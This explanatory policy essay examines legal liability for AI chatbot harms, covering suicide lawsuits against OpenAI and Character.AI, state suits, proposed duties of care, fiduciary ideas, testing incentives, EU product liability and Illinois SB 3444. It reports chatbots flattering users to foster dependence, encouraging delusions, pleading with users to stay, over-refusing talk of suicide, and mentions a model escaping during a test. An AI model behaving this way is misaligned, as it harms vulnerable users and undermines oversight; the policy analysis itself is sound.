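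A frontier model might never cause a catastrophe. Chatbots are more likely to harm one person at a time, in ways that can recur thousands of times. People also tell chatbots how they feel, so the company holds much of the evidence of harm. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was roughly 1.2 million people a week. Many of them were probably in distress before they used it, so the figure doesn't measure harm done by ChatGPT. But if a company can identify these conversations well enough to count the people having them, it can also check how its chatbot responds.

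A regulator can use such data to show that a feature harms users overall, even if no single victim can prove that it caused their injury. Suppose Alder lets its chatbot message users first to bring them back, and serious self-harm among users rises from 10 to 12 cases per 100,000. The feature accounts for 2 of the 12 cases, so the chance that it caused any one victim's self-harm is about 17%. If courts required more than 50%, all 12 victims would lose. A regulator enforcing a statutory duty could rely on the overall increase, though Alder would need about four million users with the feature and four million without it to detect such a small increase reliably.

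### Two lawsuits over deaths

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that the company neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they also allege that OpenAI had technology to block users who asked for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for self-harm. The parents later alleged that OpenAI had twice loosened its rules on conversations about suicide in the year before he died.

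OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it he had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. The company also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which require users under 18 to have a parent's permission.

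OpenAI could cite the 100 referrals as evidence that a safeguard was working, while the family could cite them as evidence that the software kept detecting danger and that a careful company might have tried something else after the first few. On the day the family sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve and acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

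A San Francisco court is now handling the Raine case together with similar ones. The motion that led to this, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), discussed eight cases, including five over the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that there were about two dozen lawsuits by July 2026 and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. The litigation could last for years.

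In an earlier case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented personalities. Her son, Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, had died by suicide in February 2024 after becoming attached to one of its characters. Garcia alleged that the company knew the app was dangerous for minors and released it without adequate protection, such as a way to direct him to help when he mentioned suicide. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to treat those words as protected speech at that stage and let most of the claims proceed. Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial and before any appeals court ruled on the First Amendment question.

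Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that Character.AI's technology will probably survive under another company. In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction. There may be little money left to pay families who have not settled.

### What eight states allege

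On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They mainly allege that the company told people, particularly parents, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists allegations that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. The states also accuse OpenAI of using flattery and imitated emotion to make people dependent, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa has a separate claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents.

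The eight states suing OpenAI want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models share human values.

Because these are consumer protection suits, the states can win on the deception claims by proving that OpenAI misled people about safety, without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. A company that had made no promises about safety would be harder to sue this way, even if it was careless. Florida went further in June with a suit that includes negligence and product liability claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

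*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that its version for teenagers reduces exposure to self-harm and violence. The company also says that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning or getting things done, and that teenage users spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it. The average is not very reassuring, because if 99 teenagers used ChatGPT for 10 minutes a day and one used it for eight hours, their average would be 14.7 minutes.

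### KOSA and Blackburn's AI bill

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and KOSA's lead co-sponsor, has also drafted an AI bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, with a duty of care for chatbots. Her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents the bill as a way to replace a patchwork of state laws with one set of federal rules. The draft includes KOSA as a separate part.

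| | KOSA's duty | The draft's chatbot duty |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes it | Social media platforms, video games, streaming services and messaging apps | Developers of AI chatbots |
| Whom it protects | Users under 17 | Users of any age |
| What needs care | Features that increase minors' activity online | The design, development and operation of the chatbot |
| Which harms | Harms to minors, such as mental health disorders and severe harassment | Foreseeable harm to users |

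KOSA's duty covers only users under 17, and of the five people whose deaths the California motion described, only Adam Raine was that young. The duty would not have covered the other four even if it had applied to ChatGPT. KOSA is also a law about social media, and a chatbot that talks to one person at a time does not obviously fit it. The wider package that the Senate committee approved does address chatbots, but *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (Birnbaum, 2026) describes privacy safeguards and "family accounts" that let parents manage a child's use. These measures help only if the parents know about the account.

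MeriTalk reports that the draft's chatbot duty covers only foreseeable harm tied to how the system is designed to operate. Harm from flattery would probably count if the developer had trained the model to please users. A developer might argue that harm from a strange reply nobody intended does not count, although failing to test for such replies is arguably part of the design.

An outline in *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from Senator Blackburn's office, added regular assessments of how features that keep people engaged contribute to psychological, physical and financial harm. The later *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* would also let attorneys general and private parties sue over defective AI systems. KOSA is weaker on enforcement, since only the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the duty of care in the version the Senate passed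 in 2024.

KOSA is much closer to becoming law than the AI bill, but the House is an obstacle. In June 2026 it passed its own child safety package, which has no duty of care, by 267 votes to 117 (Stanciuc, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*, 2026).

### The case for a chatbot duty

Brandie Nonnecke, policy director at Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues for a federal duty in *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* (Nonnecke, 2026). Nearly 30% of American teenagers use chatbots daily, and one in five ask them for mental health advice. Courts can compensate a family only after a child has suffered harm, and parents cannot anticipate every way a chatbot might manipulate a child. Nonnecke argues that Congress should not rely on lawsuits alone to address these harms, just as it did not for toys and cars.

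Nonnecke responds to the objection that a duty of care would stifle innovation by arguing that carmakers and toymakers still thrive after decades of safety rules, and that government crash ratings gave carmakers a reason to compete on safety. This history is encouraging, but it mostly supports measures more specific than a duty of care. American officials made cars safer with detailed standards for parts such as seat belts and with crash tests whose results anyone could compare.

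Her colleagues at Americans for Responsible Innovation come closer to that model. They want companies to test chatbots for risks to minors and publish the results. In October 2026 the non-profit Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" because it did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. OpenAI could probably have found this failure before release, since an outside group found it just by talking to the chatbot.

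### Free speech, privacy, vagueness and small firms

Reason (2025) objects that a KOSA-style duty would make companies suppress huge amounts of content. A chatbot company that feared being sued over any mention of suicide might make its chatbot refuse to discuss it, and a teenager looking for help would get none. KOSA's supporters can answer that the bill regulates the design of features, not opinions, but this is less convincing for chatbots because their words are the product. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by requiring chatbots to offer specific help, such as a crisis line, while leaving them free to discuss suicide. Such a rule would still carry some legal risk because of the *NetChoice* ruling on children's online safety.

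The privacy objection is strongest against rules that apply only to minors. To treat teenagers differently, a company has to find out which users are teenagers, and adults may have to prove their age too. IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights* describes age checks in Blackburn's draft, with limits on how long companies can keep the data. A duty to users of all ages avoids some of this, because a company can give every user in crisis the same help without knowing their age.

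ITIF's *AI and kids safety need separate solutions not new problems* (2026) argues that "reasonable care" and "reasonably foreseeable" are so vague that developers would face a "minefield of litigation" and spend money on lawyers instead of safety. Regulators could write clear guidance more easily for chatbots than for frontier models, because many of the harms are known and easy to test for. Detailed laws have their own problems. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year, and McQue's *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (2026) reports that technology companies are pushing for wording that exempts some of their key products. An exemption would be easier to notice in a general duty.

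Nonnecke replies that a start-up would probably not face the same expectations as a large company, because reasonable care depends on the situation. This is only partly right, since even a hobbyist has to know the field's common techniques. It also seems wrong to expect less protection for a child who chooses a small company's app. Teenagers may even prefer apps with fewer safeguards. A better compromise would require everyone to take basic precautions, such as testing how a chatbot responds to talk of suicide, and require only large companies to take expensive ones, such as statistical studies of users.

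### Should a chatbot company act like a trustee?

A fiduciary is someone trusted to act for another person, such as a trustee who manages a child's inheritance. Fiduciaries have stricter duties than ordinary businesses. A shop can sell customers things they don't need, but a trustee who invests the child's money in a company the trustee owns has done wrong even if the investment makes a profit.

In August 2026, the philosopher Benjamin Lange argued in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that developers of AI assistants owe fiduciary duties to long-term users. The developer controls how the assistant behaves, the user cannot check whose interests it serves, and over months the user comes to rely on it. Lange accepts that these conditions are not enough, since employers also have power over their workers without being fiduciaries. He argues that the duties arise because the developer has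 also designed an assistant that presents itself as acting for the user and invites trust. On this view, a company can't escape the duties by disclaiming them in its terms of service.

Lange derives four duties. Loyalty forbids the developer from putting its interest in keeping users engaged ahead of the users' own interests. Candour requires it to tell users about important changes, and good faith limits the reasons it can have for making them. Care includes an obligation to find out about harm.

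The obligation to monitor conversations for gradual harm adds the most to an ordinary duty of care. Someone who slips into delusion or isolation over several months may see nothing wrong in any single conversation, but the developer can see the pattern by comparing many long conversations. Lange argues that a developer breaches its duty if it could look for such patterns and doesn't, whether or not anyone could have prevented the harm. If a developer claims that monitoring costs too much, reviewers with no commercial tie to it should be able to examine its data and cost estimates and publish what they find.

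Monitoring also gives the company more power over its users. It might respond by encrypting conversations so that nobody can read them, which protects privacy but also lets the company avoid knowing about harm. Lange would judge that decision by the company's documented reasons, but lawyers can document a respectable reason for almost anything. A more useful test would be whether the company had tried safeguards that work without staff reading the chats, such as software on the user's phone.

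Under the duty of loyalty, a company must remove a conflict of interest if it can. Otherwise it must keep the conflict from affecting its decisions, for example by separating the staff who pursue engagement from those who design the chatbot's behaviour. If neither is possible, it must stop the activity that causes the conflict. This would be demanding for any company that trains its chatbot to keep people talking. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites leaked documents showing that Meta was training chatbots to message users first in order to "improve re-engagement and user retention".

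A candour requirement could reduce safety if a legislature made it too strict. Lange wants companies to announce important changes in advance, because sudden ones can hurt people. After an unannounced update to Replika, a companion app, the share of posts about mental health in its user community rose about fivefold. But in 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and a long notice period would have kept the flattering version in use. A company should be able to make an urgent repair first and explain it the same day.

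The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen have criticised broader plans to treat online platforms as fiduciaries. They argue that such companies have a built-in conflict of interest, that the duties would be hard to enforce at scale, and that the fiduciary label could displace stronger measures. Lange replies by limiting the proposal to long-term relationships with AI assistants and by presenting it as an addition to regulation. This answers the objection about displacing stronger measures better than the one about enforcement, because the proposal describes how companies should organise themselves and gives users no legal remedy. A legislature could adopt the rules on monitoring and conflicts of interest without classifying companies as fiduciaries.

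### From launch to a warning sign

Suppose Alder is about to launch a general chatbot and expects a million teenagers to use it each week.

*Before launch*, Alder should test the chatbot in long conversations, where OpenAI found its own safeguards less reliable. Clinicians could help design 1,000 simulated conversations, each several hundred messages long, in which a teenager's mood slowly gets worse. If the chatbot fails to suggest a crisis line in 40 of them, its failure rate in conversations like these is roughly 3–5%. Alder can fix the problem, repeat the test with new conversations and publish both results. It should also drop features that exploit attachment, such as characters that claim to be human or plead with a user to stay. Bonuses for the managers who approve the launch should not depend on how long people use the chatbot.

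*During use*, Alder needs software that looks for immediate danger and for gradual changes, such as a user who chats later and later into the night and stops mentioning friends. False alarms will be common. Suppose 1,500 of a million teenagers (0.15%) show signs of suicidal planning in a week. Software that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce 1,350 correct flags and nearly 10,000 false ones, so about one flag in eight would be correct.

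The automatic response should therefore do little harm when the flag is wrong. The chatbot can drop any role-play, ask directly whether the user is safe and offer a crisis line, without ending the conversation and leaving the person alone. To protect privacy, Alder can store the software's scores instead of extra copies of the chats, keep the scores from its advertising staff, and let trained reviewers read only the most worrying conversations. Adam Raine's parents allege that there were 23 high-confidence flags in his case. If Alder sent each user's third such flag to a reviewer, someone would step in long before the 23rd.

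*After a warning sign*, the reviewer has to decide whether to contact someone. Alder should call the emergency services if a user seems to be in imminent danger. Telling a parent will often make sense too, but not if the teenager has described abuse at home, so Alder should have child protection specialists write that part of the procedure.

Some warning signs concern the product rather than a single user. Suppose Alder finds that teenagers who turn on the chatbot's long-term memory are twice as likely to trigger a flag three months later. The feature may be harming them, or lonely teenagers may be more likely to turn it on. Alder could switch the feature off for minors within a week, report the finding to the regulator, and study existing records for signs of which came first, the loneliness or the use of the feature. Its lawyers may worry that switching the feature off would look like an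 admission of fault, but American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later repair to prove earlier negligence.

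## How should liability treat a developer who does not look for dangers?

Alder's lawyers might also advise it not to study the memory feature. If a study links the feature to self-harm and a teenager later dies, the parents can demand the study in court and use it to show that Alder knew. Without a study, they have to show that Alder should have known, which is harder.

A bad result can also help plaintiffs prove that the product causes that kind of injury. Ramakrishnan points out that it exposes the company to punitive damages as well as compensation, because it can show that the company knowingly ignored a risk.

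A good test result can protect the company. In the lawsuit over Adam Raine's death, OpenAI argues in its defence that GPT-4o, the model he used, passed thorough tests that covered users' mental health. His parents rely on the same tests, alleging that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into a week to launch a day before a Google product, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled staff who wanted more time. When a company decides whether to run a test, it doesn't know if the result will help it or someone suing it.

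A disclosure rule can give companies a reason not to look for dangers. Since 1976, American chemical companies have had to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if they learn that a chemical poses a substantial risk, but for decades they could sell most chemicals without testing them. In 1998 the EPA reviewed nearly 3,000 chemicals sold in large quantities and found that 43% had no public results from any of six basic toxicity tests. The reporting duty was probably not the main reason, since tests cost money and some companies may have had unpublished results. But a company that ran no tests had no test results to report. SB 53's quarterly summaries have the same weakness.

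### A $1 million test

Suppose Alder can run a test for $1 million. The test has a 10% chance of finding a flaw that would cost $30 million to fix and otherwise cause $100 million of damage. If Alder tests, it expects to pay $4 million, which is $1 million for the test plus a 10% chance of a $30 million repair. If it doesn't test, the expected damage is $10 million. Testing therefore saves $6 million on average, but Alder's own savings depend on the liability rule.

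| Liability rule | Alder's expected cost if it tests | Alder's expected cost if it doesn't | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liable only for flaws it knew about | $4 million | $0 | No |
| Liable for flaws it should have known about | $4 million | $10 million × the chance of being held liable | Only if that chance exceeds 40% |
| Strict liability | $4 million | $10 million | Yes |

Negligence law is closest to the "should have known" rule. The 40% has to cover everything that could go wrong for the victims. For example, they might fail to trace the damage to Alder or to convince a jury that a careful company would have run the test.

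The table assumes that the test always finds the flaw, the repair always works, and an unrepaired flaw always causes the damage. It also assumes that Alder can pay the full $100 million and cares only about money, and it leaves out legal fees and lost customers. For strict liability, it assumes that every victim sues and can prove that the model caused the harm.

Strict liability works less well without some of these assumptions. If Alder has less than $40 million, a 10% chance of losing everything costs it less than the test and possible repair, so it doesn't test. It also skips the test if victims can trace the damage to its model only a third of the time, because its expected payment falls to about $3.3 million.

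An unreliable test changes the negligence calculation. Suppose the test finds the flaw only half the time, and courts excuse a developer that ran it. Testing would then cost Alder $2.5 million, so Alder would test if its chance of being held liable for skipping the test exceeded 25%. But that chance may also be lower, because victims would find it harder to prove that the test would have helped them.

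### Why strict liability is only a partial cure

Ramakrishnan thinks companies would have reasons to avoid bad news even without lawsuits, since it can scare off customers and attract public scrutiny. Regulators can require tests or disclosure from makers of cars and chemicals, which partly offsets these incentives. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable regulation for AI, although the EU's AI Act now requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them.

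Under strict liability, Alder can't avoid paying by saying it didn't know of a danger. But Ramakrishnan argues that Alder could still be better off without a test result, because proof that it knew can lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering.

Suppose the $30 million repair leaves a 20% chance of the damage, and a jury that learns Alder knew about the flaw would triple the award to $300 million. If Alder finds the flaw, it expects to pay $30 million for the repair and $60 million in damages. Testing then has an expected cost of $1 million plus a tenth of that $90 million, or $10 million, the same as Alder expects to pay if it never looks. If the award were any larger, Alder would skip the test even under strict liability. The US Supreme Court has suggested that when compensation is substantial, punitive damages may have to be no larger than the compensation itself.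 That limit would cap the award at $200 million and lower the expected cost of testing to $8 million, so Alder would still test.

Strict liability also gives developers a reason to avoid leaving evidence of which model caused the harm. Victims have more trouble tracing an attack to a model whose weights are public, so a developer concerned only with lawsuits might publish the weights even though doing so is riskier. Under negligence law, a jury could find that publishing them was careless, which gives the developer some reason not to. Ramakrishnan notes that strict liability removes this reason, because careful and careless developers owe the same damages.

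Negligence lawsuits can also reveal more information, because plaintiffs have to investigate what the company did wrong. Some studies have found that the resulting damage to a company's reputation deters it more than the money it has to pay. Plaintiffs who can win without proving fault have less reason to investigate. Ramakrishnan doubts the difference would be large, because plaintiffs who want punitive damages would still look for evidence of misconduct.

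Ramakrishnan prefers negligence overall, with some changes to make breach easier to prove. In the example, however, strict liability is better at getting Alder to test, as long as Alder can pay, victims can trace the harm, and punitive damages stay moderate. The first two conditions may not hold for frontier AI in the cases that matter most.

### A duty to investigate

A legislature can avoid much of this problem by requiring the test. Alder's lawyers can't advise it to stay ignorant if skipping the test is illegal, and its rivals gain no advantage because they have to run the test too.

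If a regulator catches one in four developers that skip the test, the fine must exceed $16 million to make testing cheaper than skipping it for a developer with no other liability. A single $1 million fine, the maximum for each violation of SB 53, would be too small even if the regulator caught every developer that skipped the test.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could also strengthen the duty through lawsuits. A developer that loses a case would pay extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harmful incident, or had not hired independent experts to look for such risks. Suppose the chance that a court holds Alder liable is only 20%. With ordinary damages, skipping the test costs Alder $2 million on average. If the extra damages more than double the award, skipping the test costs over $4 million on average, so Alder runs it.

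Directors and senior managers could have to pay for a catastrophe with their own money if their company had hired no independent experts. This would give them a reason to care even if the company would go bankrupt. They could pay only a tiny fraction of a $1 billion loss, but the threat of losing their savings might make them hire the experts.

These penalties still depend on a victim winning a lawsuit, so they would do little about harm that nobody can trace. In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. In the 2026 article, Ramakrishnan instead concludes that changes to liability probably can't overcome developers' incentive to avoid evidence, and that the law must require them to investigate and have independent people check that they do it well.

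A duty to investigate works best for known dangers, because a regulator can only order tests that already exist, such as a test of whether a model helps people with biological weapons. Alder could also run a required test badly on purpose, so the regulator needs to see how Alder ran the test as well as the score.

### Strict liability for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published a strict liability bill in July 2026 for American states to copy. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would classify developing and releasing frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity, like storing explosives. Developers could not use a model's unexpected behaviour as a defence.

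A harm would count as catastrophic if it killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, caused more than $1 billion in property damage, or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. The deaths and injuries could come from one event or add up over 12 months. The $100 million flaw in the example would usually fall below these thresholds, so Alder's incentive to look for it would still come from ordinary negligence law.

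The best argument from the bill's supporters is about evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims can't prove carelessness when the company holds the records of its testing and safety decisions. Under the bill, victims would not need those records to show that Alder skipped a test. They would still have to prove that its model caused the harm, and the bill doesn't require developers to keep logs that would help them do so.

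Strict liability also gives developers a reason to invent tests, which negligence law mostly doesn't. Suppose the harm from the flaw and the cost of repairing it are both ten times larger, so the bill applies, and no existing test can find the flaw. A "should have known" rule gives Alder little reason to develop one. Under strict liability, the flaw costs Alder an average of $100 million if it stays hidden and $30 million if Alder can find and repair it, so Alder would be willing to spend up to $70 million to invent a reliable test.

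This incentive weakens when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. The institute says that no insurer could absorb the worst losses, but its bill doesn't require developers to hold a minimum amount of money. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer facing bankruptcy either way might as well choose the more profitable of two releases, even if that release could do five times as much damage. Under negligence law, the company's lawyers could at least argue that more testing might spare the company from paying.

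Strict liability can also discourage useful releases. Suppose a model that finds software flaws would earn Alder $15 million, save other people $60 million by helping them repair their systems, and cause $20 million of expected damage by helping criminals. Society would gain $55 million, but Alder would lose $5 million under strict liability. Under negligence law, a court could consider the benefits to other people. The institute's bill covers only catastrophes, so it would affect far fewer releases than general strict liability, but these would include releases of the most capable models.

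Under the bill's separate rule for open weights, a developer that publishes them would be liable for five years for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm, including harm from models that others derive from its own. But Alder could argue that it couldn't have foreseen what people would do with its model, and this argument might be easier for a developer that had studied the question less. A legislature that wants strict liability should remove "reasonably foreseeable" or require the developer to test for misuse before it publishes the weights.

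The bill would exempt ordinary users, universities and companies that build on someone else's model. It would also void contracts that make those companies pay a frontier developer's damages.

### Product liability

Under product liability law, the seller of a defective product can owe damages for injuries the product causes. Because the claim is about the defect, plaintiffs can sometimes win without proving that the seller was careless. American courts disagree about whether software is a product. A California state court ruled in 2023 that social media platforms were not products, but a federal judge later treated the chatbot in the Character.AI case as a product.

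The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, another model bill, would have courts consider a developer's testing when deciding whether a frontier model was defective. A court would ask whether the tests were rigorous and independent enough, and whether the developer had tested the model again after a major change. The developer would have to keep test results, activity logs and incident reports for at least six years after release. If it couldn't produce them, the court could assume that the missing records would have counted against the developer. Alder would therefore gain much less by choosing not to look for dangers, because it would have to explain why it had no records.

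Following common industry practice would not be a complete defence either. Distributors and companies that build on a model could share liability with its developer, which would give them a reason to ask for the model's test results before using it.

Ramakrishnan objects to relying on product liability mainly because it covers only harm from products that a company sells or distributes. It might not help the victims if a thief stole Alder's weights or if an unreleased model escaped during a test, as OpenAI's did. Negligence law covers both situations in principle.

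### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The manufacturer owes compensation for harm caused by a defect even if the manufacturer was careful. Individuals can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to their personal property or data. Businesses can't claim, so the directive wouldn't help a company whose servers an AI agent had broken into.

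Suppose Alder releases a new chatbot in January 2027 and a teenager in Lyon is hurt after following its advice. If the family presents enough evidence to make its claim plausible, the court can order Alder to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read them.

If Alder refuses, the court presumes that the chatbot is defective. The court also presumes a defect if the family shows that the chatbot malfunctioned in an obvious way during normal use, or that it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm. If the technology is so complex that the family still has excessive difficulty proving a defect, they need only show that one is likely. The court can make a similar presumption about whether the defect caused the injury. Alder can try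 to disprove any of these presumptions.

The directive makes it risky to hide a test, but it doesn't directly penalise a company that never ran one, because a court can order Alder to disclose only the evidence it has. The family could argue that Alder broke a mandatory safety rule by skipping an evaluation that the AI Act requires, though it is uncertain whether courts will accept this argument.

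Manufacturers have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, so Alder's own ignorance is irrelevant. In a 1997 case about the EU's earlier directive, the Court of Justice held that the defence depends on the most advanced accessible knowledge, not on what the manufacturer or its industry knew. A legal adviser to the court gave an example of inaccessible knowledge: research published only in Chinese in a local journal in Manchuria, which a European company could hardly be expected to have read.

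Alder couldn't use this defence if it missed a danger because its prompts were clumsy and biologists elsewhere already knew how to write better ones. It probably could use it for an ability that no existing method would have revealed. But if Alder runs the chatbot on its own servers, the defence also depends on what people learn after the launch. Suppose Alder launches the chatbot in January, researchers publish a test that reveals the defect in June, and the chatbot injures someone in September. Alder can't defend itself by showing that nobody knew how to detect the defect at launch.

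Some countries may disallow the defence. Finland and Luxembourg disallowed it under the earlier directive, so their rules were closer to pure strict liability.

The directive is harder on deliberate ignorance than American negligence law. Victims don't have to show that Alder should have run a particular test, and proof that Alder knew about the danger doesn't increase the compensation. The directive also doesn't reduce a company's liability when someone else contributed to the harm, so Alder would still be liable for a defective safeguard that a criminal exploited.

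### Safe harbours and Illinois SB 3444

A safe harbour like the one proposed for outside researchers could also protect developers. In theory, a developer that is less afraid of lawsuits will test more and publish more of what it finds.

In February 2026, Democratic State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced a safe harbour for frontier developers in Illinois. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), known as SB 3444, a developer would not have been liable for "critical harms" unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm had to kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of property damage. It also had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that, without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

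To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its risk assessments at release. The protocol needed only a high-level summary of the tests, danger thresholds, safeguards and security measures, and the developer could redact trade secrets and other proprietary information. The developer could skip both documents if it did not reasonably foresee any important difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated.

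A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's code for general-purpose models, or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models. The EU code is demanding, so following it might have led to better testing. But a developer could choose the easier route of writing its own protocol.

OpenAI supported SB 3444. Spokesperson Jamie Radice said that such approaches reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). Another OpenAI representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, testified in favour of a single federal framework instead of inconsistent state rules. The bill would have expired if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

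Anthropic opposed the bill. Its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Anthropic backed a different bill, which would have required safety plans and incident reports and made developers liable for some serious harm to children. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that companies engaged in very dangerous activities are usually liable for more than intentional or reckless harm, and that intent would be very hard to prove with AI. Weil, who favours strict liability, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get almost complete protection in return for very little.

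The critics are right, particularly about testing. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk. A developer that ran the $1 million test, found the flaw and released the model anyway might lose its protection, but one that never ran the test would probably be only careless and keep it. SB 3444 would therefore have come close to the example's rule that a company is liable only for flaws it knew about. If Alder had promised the test in its protocol, it would have had to run it to stay protected, so it had a reason not to make that promise.

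The bill would also have protected developers most in the worst disasters. If a model helped someone make a weapon that killed 99 people and injured nobody else, the victims' families could have sued for ordinary negligence, but with 100 deaths they would have had to prove recklessness.

SB 3444 went to the Senate's committee on AI and social media on 18 February, with a later deadline of 24 April, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. The full Senate never voted on it. On 22 May it went back to the Assignments committee under a rule for bills that miss their deadlines (BillTrack50, 2026).

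Illinois passed a different bill, SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed, according to Zimmermann's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes a law much like California's that also requires yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028. An auditor could notice that Alder had skipped an obvious test, but the public would see only a high-level summary of the audit.

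A narrower safe harbour could still be useful. Under a policy it revised in 2000, the EPA waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own audits, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60 days. The company must still repair any environmental harm, and the policy doesn't stop victims from suing.

A legislature could similarly exempt Alder from punitive damages if Alder found a flaw, promptly told a regulator, and took reasonable steps to prevent harm. In the example with the imperfect repair and the tripled award, this would cut the expected cost of testing from $10 million to $6 million. Under strict liability, Alder would then test, and the victims would still get full compensation. Under negligence law, testing would save Alder money only if Alder had more than a 60% chance of being held liable. Courts could raise that chance by presuming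 that any standard test Alder had skipped would have found the flaw, unless Alder proved otherwise.
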